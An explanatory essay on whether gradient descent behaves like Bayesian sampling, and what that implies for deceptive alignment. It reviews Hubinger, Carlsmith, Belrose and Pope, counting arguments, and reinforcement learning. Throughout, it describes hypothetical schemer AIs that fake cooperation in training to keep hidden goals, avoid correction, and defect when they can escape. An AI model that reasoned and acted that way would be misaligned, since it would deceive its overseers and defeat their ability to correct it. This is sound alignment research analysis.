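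Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found a more persistent effect of training order. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, on facts about 16,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random strings. They trained the model in six stages, each covering a different group of people, with five passes through the data in each stage. A linear classifier, or probe, could then use the model's activations to distinguish names in the first stage from names in the last, with over 90 percent accuracy on names the probe hadn't been trained on. The researchers had reset the optimizer between stages, so information carried over in the optimizer can't explain this.

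Next they trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent but then stayed mostly flat, so longer training of this kind doesn't seem to erase the trace. When the data were mixed from the start, the probe's accuracy was 50 percent.

This comparison is unusually clean because the names are random and the six sets are otherwise similar, so the combined data contains no information about which people came first. A posterior sample depends only on the combined data, and a probe should do no better than chance on it. The weights after staged training therefore can't be a typical posterior sample, however long the mixed training lasted.

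But the probe reads internal activations, while the Bayesian sampling hypothesis concerns only the function a network computes. The model could keep the trace without its answers changing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues got a model to report the stage of a new name with 79.8 percent accuracy, but only after fine-tuning it to do so, and with no mixed training beforehand. The trace was also too general to reliably identify which stage had contained a specific question. The probe was only about 60 percent accurate at this, and the signal vanished after mixed training.

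*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) examines methods that make a model forget certain examples by using gradients on those examples alone. If the model was trained in stages, no such method can reliably produce the model that training without those examples would have produced, unless it accounts for the order of the stages. Two models trained on the same stages in different orders could therefore give the same answers now but respond differently to the same further training.

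## What arguments about deceptive AI assume about the training path

A deceptively aligned AI system would behave well in training only so that it could pursue a different goal later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A capable schemer and an honest system would behave alike throughout training, so researchers can't tell from training performance which one training will produce. Alignment researchers took up the Bayesian sampling hypothesis because it suggests a way to predict this. If the path of training doesn't matter, they can ask which of the functions that perform well have the most prior probability. Otherwise, they have to work out what the network learns first and what it can learn from there.

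### Hubinger's two scenarios

In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly toward the view that the training path doesn't matter, but he thought the opposite view was plausible too. He therefore argued each case separately in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* and concluded that training favors deception in both.

He assumes that the training tasks are so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Three kinds of model could then perform perfectly. An internally aligned model has the trainers' goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model's goal is to find out what the trainers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and cooperates so that training won't change it.

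For the case where the training path matters, Hubinger considers how many changes gradient descent must make to reach each kind of model, and how much each change improves performance. Early in training, a model learns rough proxies for its task, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always at the right edge. It also learns about the world, eventually including its own training. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect its proxies before it understood the training process. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because refining the proxies brings diminishing returns and gradient descent would improve the model's knowledge at the same time.

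The model will then know more about what its trainers want than its proxies reflect. Gradient descent could replace the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge, but the pointer is hard to get right. For example, a duckling treats the first thing it sees as its mother, and this simple pointer fails if it sees a human first. Alternatively, gradient descent could turn the proxies into long-term goals. A model that understands training and wants coins forever can work out that it should cooperate for now. Hubinger argues that this change is small and has a large, immediate benefit. Afterward the model performs equally well whatever its goal is, so training does almost nothing to correct the goal.

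For the case where the path doesn't matter, Hubinger compares the finished models. All three need the same knowledge and planning ability, so he looks at how much code it would take to specify their goals. The trainers' goal may be complicated, but a schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Schemers are slower, because they have to reason from their own goal to the conclusion that they should cooperate. Hubinger doubts that a preference for speed would prevent deception, since it would also hurt performance. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models that fit the training data had the worst test loss.

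Hebbar and Hubinger also suggested that if SGD is roughly a Bayesian sampler, researchers might be able to make training follow a prior of their choice, such as one that penalizes large circuits or slow computation. They thought strong path dependence would make this almost impossible. One of them wrote in a footnote that he mostly disbelieved the conclusions people draw from the work of Mingard and colleagues.

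### Whether the first scenario needs path dependence

A reader of the talk objected that Hubinger's assumptions may not produce path dependence, because reordering the same data makes no difference if every step lowers the loss over the whole training set. The reader added that if training does nothing but lower the loss, the analysis predicts a model that need not generalize, deceptively or otherwise.

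The first part of the objection is right about the order of the data, although different starting weights could still lead to different models. But Hubinger's story doesn't depend on runs differing, only on gradient descent being unable to skip the stages. Every run could go through the same stages and end in deception, just as every run on a staircase function could learn the terms in the same order.

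Carlsmith asks separately whether different starting weights would change the result, whether a slightly different training process would, and whether it matters that SGD builds a model in steps instead of jumping to the end. The random-sampling hypothesis implies that the steps don't matter. Carlsmith notes that the differences between fine-tuned copies of BERT are compatible with that. He also notes that the steps could still matter in grokking, which Hubinger cites as evidence for low path dependence. All runs might converge on one algorithm because it is the one that gradual changes can reach.

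He compares this with evolution, which apparently has difficulty producing wheels because it has to build organisms gradually. He considers the results of Mingard and colleagues weak evidence that the steps in training don't matter. He counts it as evidence that the steps do matter if the order of tasks affects a model's final performance. He guesses that the path matters.

Whether gradient descent acts like random sampling matters little to Hubinger's view of the risk of deception but a great deal to Carlsmith's. Carlsmith thinks a comparison of finished models probably favors honest ones, because the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simple goal. He thinks schemers are most likely to arise when training happens to produce a suitable goal early and then fails to change it. He estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that standard methods would produce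 a schemer when used to train a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its situation.

The training path also matters for preventing deception. Carlsmith suggests training against long-term goals before a model understands its situation, and Hubinger suggests inspecting a model's proxies early and correcting them. Both proposals depend on early changes lasting. If training sampled exactly from the posterior, a given set of corrective examples would have the same effect at any point in training.

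### Three ways to count

Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" is that SGD will probably select a schemer because more schemers than honest models perform well. Many goals would lead a schemer to cooperate in training, such as having more paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, but an honest model that earns reward for collecting coins needs a goal closely tied to those coins.

Carlsmith hesitates to accept this argument, because it treats SGD as equally likely to select any of the models. SGD may favor some models over others, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may choose it even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways a model could become a schemer are a reason to take scheming seriously unless there is a good argument against it.

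Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Almost none of these functions get even half of the other problems right. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, but such networks generalize. They estimate a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers.

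One commenter replied that simpler functions correspond to more weight settings, so counting weight settings can predict that the network will generalize. This defends counting arguments in general, but it doesn't show what result the same method would give for schemers.

Suppose that one honest function and 1,000 deceptive functions fit the training data. The honest function has a million weight settings and each deceptive function has 100. Suppose also that a setting for a deceptive function is 50 times as probable under the initialization distribution as a setting for the honest one. These numbers are invented:

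| What one counts | Honest | Deceptive | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Weight settings | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
| Prior mass | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 83% |

Under a Gaussian distribution, moving just one weight from zero to 2.8 standard deviations away is enough to reduce the density by a factor of 50. The Bayesian sampling hypothesis implies that prior mass is the right measure. Counting goals would give yet another answer, because networks with the same goal can compute many different functions.

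*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares counting an AI's possible goals to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to sample. The post argues that counting goals has the same flaw, and that people should study the process that selects the AI instead.

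The Bayesian sampling hypothesis would specify how training selects a network's weights. One commenter suggested considering every possible setting of the weights in a very large transformer, and guessed that only a vanishingly small fraction of the settings that produce superintelligence would produce a friendly one. The author thought this was a more reasonable starting point, but replied with an analogy to evolution. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily.

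In the analogy, evolution selects animals that can survive, not just intelligent ones. Similarly, the posterior depends on all of the training data, which many superintelligent networks would fit badly. The fraction that matters is the share of friendly networks among those that fit the data, which the commenter did not estimate.

### Which functions have more prior mass

In a discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay from 2025 or later, one commenter argued that counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. The commenter reasoned that a description that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. The unused bits can take any value, and each value gives a different goal. If a model can already scheme, nearly all of these goals would lead it to cooperate in training, so their combined probability could be large even if each goal is unlikely. The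 commenter conceded that the argument assumes the ability to scheme, and that the extra computation scheming requires counts against schemers.

Another participant replied with the example of a game-playing network that had learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless strange rules also fit the new data. The intended rule was apparently simpler than the others. The first commenter answered that this network was far from capable of scheming, and that a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was.

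A reader of *How likely is deceptive alignment?* questioned whether schemers have simpler goals. A schemer has to know what its trainers want in order to pretend to want it, and an honest model can use that same knowledge directly as its goal. Carlsmith also thinks that a schemer's goal is simpler only in how it points to a concept, since both kinds of model need the concept itself.

Suppose a model has a million concepts that could serve as goals. Picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, so choosing a simpler goal can't save more than that. If each bit halves the prior mass, the saving increases the prior mass by at most a factor of about a million. The machinery for reasoning about training and watching for a chance to defect could easily take more than 20 bits, but nobody has measured the size of the machinery or the saving. The conversion from bits to mass is also uncertain, because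 the coding-theorem bound allows simple functions to be rare.

Hubinger doesn't know how large the gap is either. He says that ten bits in favor of deception might be manageable, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change in how people train AI. The size of the gap affects how accurate the hypothesis needs to be. If the posterior predicts how often training finds each function to within a factor of ten, the predicted odds between schemers and honest models can be off by a factor of 100, or about 6.6 bits. That error could reverse the prediction if the gap were five bits, but it wouldn't matter if the gap were 10,000.

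The gap is also far too small to detect with current measurements, since Scherlis and Belrose couldn't determine the error in their volume estimate even for a small language model. So even if the hypothesis is exactly true, we can't use it to predict whether training will favor deceptive or honest functions.

Theory doesn't yet answer the question either. Quintin Pope reviewed 16 papers on inductive bias in an installment of his *Alignment Papers Roundup*. Researchers can use the neural tangent kernel to find which functions a network learns most easily, and can rank those functions by how rapidly their outputs vary. But Pope points out that ranking them by traits such as deceptiveness is much harder. He sees this difficulty as the main obstacle to using the theory in alignment. He recommends studying language models after pretraining, when their kernels may have adapted to meaningful behavior.

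He mainly concluded that SGD has many biases of its own. Even its step size pushes networks toward flatter regions, and biases like this could move training away from the posterior.

In the later essay, Belrose and Pope nevertheless suggest that a known bias makes scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly with the input, but a schemer must change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This is weak evidence, because language models can already reverse an answer when someone adds the word "not", and Pope's review mentions a way to remove the bias without harming performance on some tasks. Belrose and Pope present the argument only briefly and promise a fuller treatment.

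### Imperfect fit and several stages of training

These arguments concern systems that differ from the small classifiers in several ways. One is how well they fit their data, since a language model always makes some errors. Carlsmith describes the hypothesis as drawing random weights until a model reaches the training performance we observe. For a language model, this could mean drawing weights until the loss is as low as the trained model's and treating all such networks alike. Another option is to use the Bayesian posterior described earlier, which gives more weight to networks with even slightly lower loss.

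Whether we use a Bayesian posterior or a cutoff on the loss can decide how likely training is to produce a schemer. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every honest one. He argues that if each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of candidates, SGD could overcome these odds in 100 extra steps. If SGD acts like random sampling, extra steps don't change the odds unless they bring in data on which schemers do worse. If a schemer's extra reasoning raises its loss by a billionth of a nat per token, the total over ten trillion tokens is 10,000 nats. The Bayesian posterior then reduces the schemer's odds by a factor of e^10,000, far more than 2¹⁰⁰, while a cutoff on the loss might not reduce them at all.

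This calculation is an illustration, not a published result, and SGD is unlikely to be nearly that sensitive, since the final loss in the repeated pretraining runs described earlier varied several million times as much between seeds. But the calculation shows that we have to decide what counts as fitting the data before we can apply the hypothesis to schemers in a language model.

Developers also train language models in stages, usually pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and Carlsmith thinks the order plausibly matters here. One could test whether the final model resembles a posterior sample conditioned on the data from every stage. One could also treat the pretrained model as a new prior, but then the probability that random weights produce a given function would no longer be the relevant quantity.

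Later comments on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* discuss the effect of pretraining on internet text. One reader thinks that AI systems will first learn a distorted version of human behavior from this text and that further training will then modify it, so the talk's simplicity analysis needs updating. Another, writing after the release of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 in 2025, worries that schemers are the most common kind of AI character in the text. If so, pretraining could make deception more likely even if random weights favor honesty.

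Hubinger said in 2022 that language models didn't yet understand that they were in training, but he predicted that they would come to understand their situation. The reader who wants the simplicity analysis updated thinks recent research on whether models recognize tests supports that prediction. That research supports one of Hubinger's assumptions, but it doesn't show that models will have long-term goals.

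### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. Its behavior determines much of its later training data, so there is no fixed training set S to condition on.

Belrose and Pope note that some forms of reinforcement learning are equivalent to Bayesian inference. If training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behavior, the ideal result is

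p(x) ∝ p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β)

Here p₀(x) is the starting model's probability of giving the answer x, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and only the second earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the second answer's probability rises to 45 percent.

But this is a distribution over answers to a given prompt, whereas the Bayesian sampling hypothesis is about a distribution over whole functions, including their behavior on prompts that never came up in training. A model could match the formula exactly on every training prompt and be honest or deceptive on other prompts.

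The hypothesis doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because an agent's early actions affect what data it later trains on. Suppose an agent can earn the same reward behind either of two doors. In some runs it happens to go left early, gets a reward and keeps going left, so these runs produce almost no data about the rooms on the right. In other runs, the opposite happens. Even if every run ended in an exact posterior sample given its own data, the final behavior would still depend on early luck.

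One could extend the hypothesis to reinforcement learning by claiming that training acts like drawing random weights until an agent earns as much reward as trained agents do. This version doesn't require a fixed dataset, but the experiments by Mingard and colleagues don't test it, because they all used fixed datasets. It could also fail in a way that the fixed-dataset version can't. If an untrained agent would try a valuable action only once in a billion episodes, training may never discover the reward, whereas random sampling would eventually find an agent that takes the action.

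When asked about models that can influence their own future training, Hubinger said his analysis would barely change. He would count everything as training until the model first has a chance to do catastrophic damage that its developers can't correct in time. That definition identifies when generalization matters most, but the model's behavior still shapes the data before then. For example, a schemer could avoid situations that would reveal or change its goal. According to Carlsmith, the claim that SGD will always reach the model it favors assumes that the model being trained can't interfere with the process.
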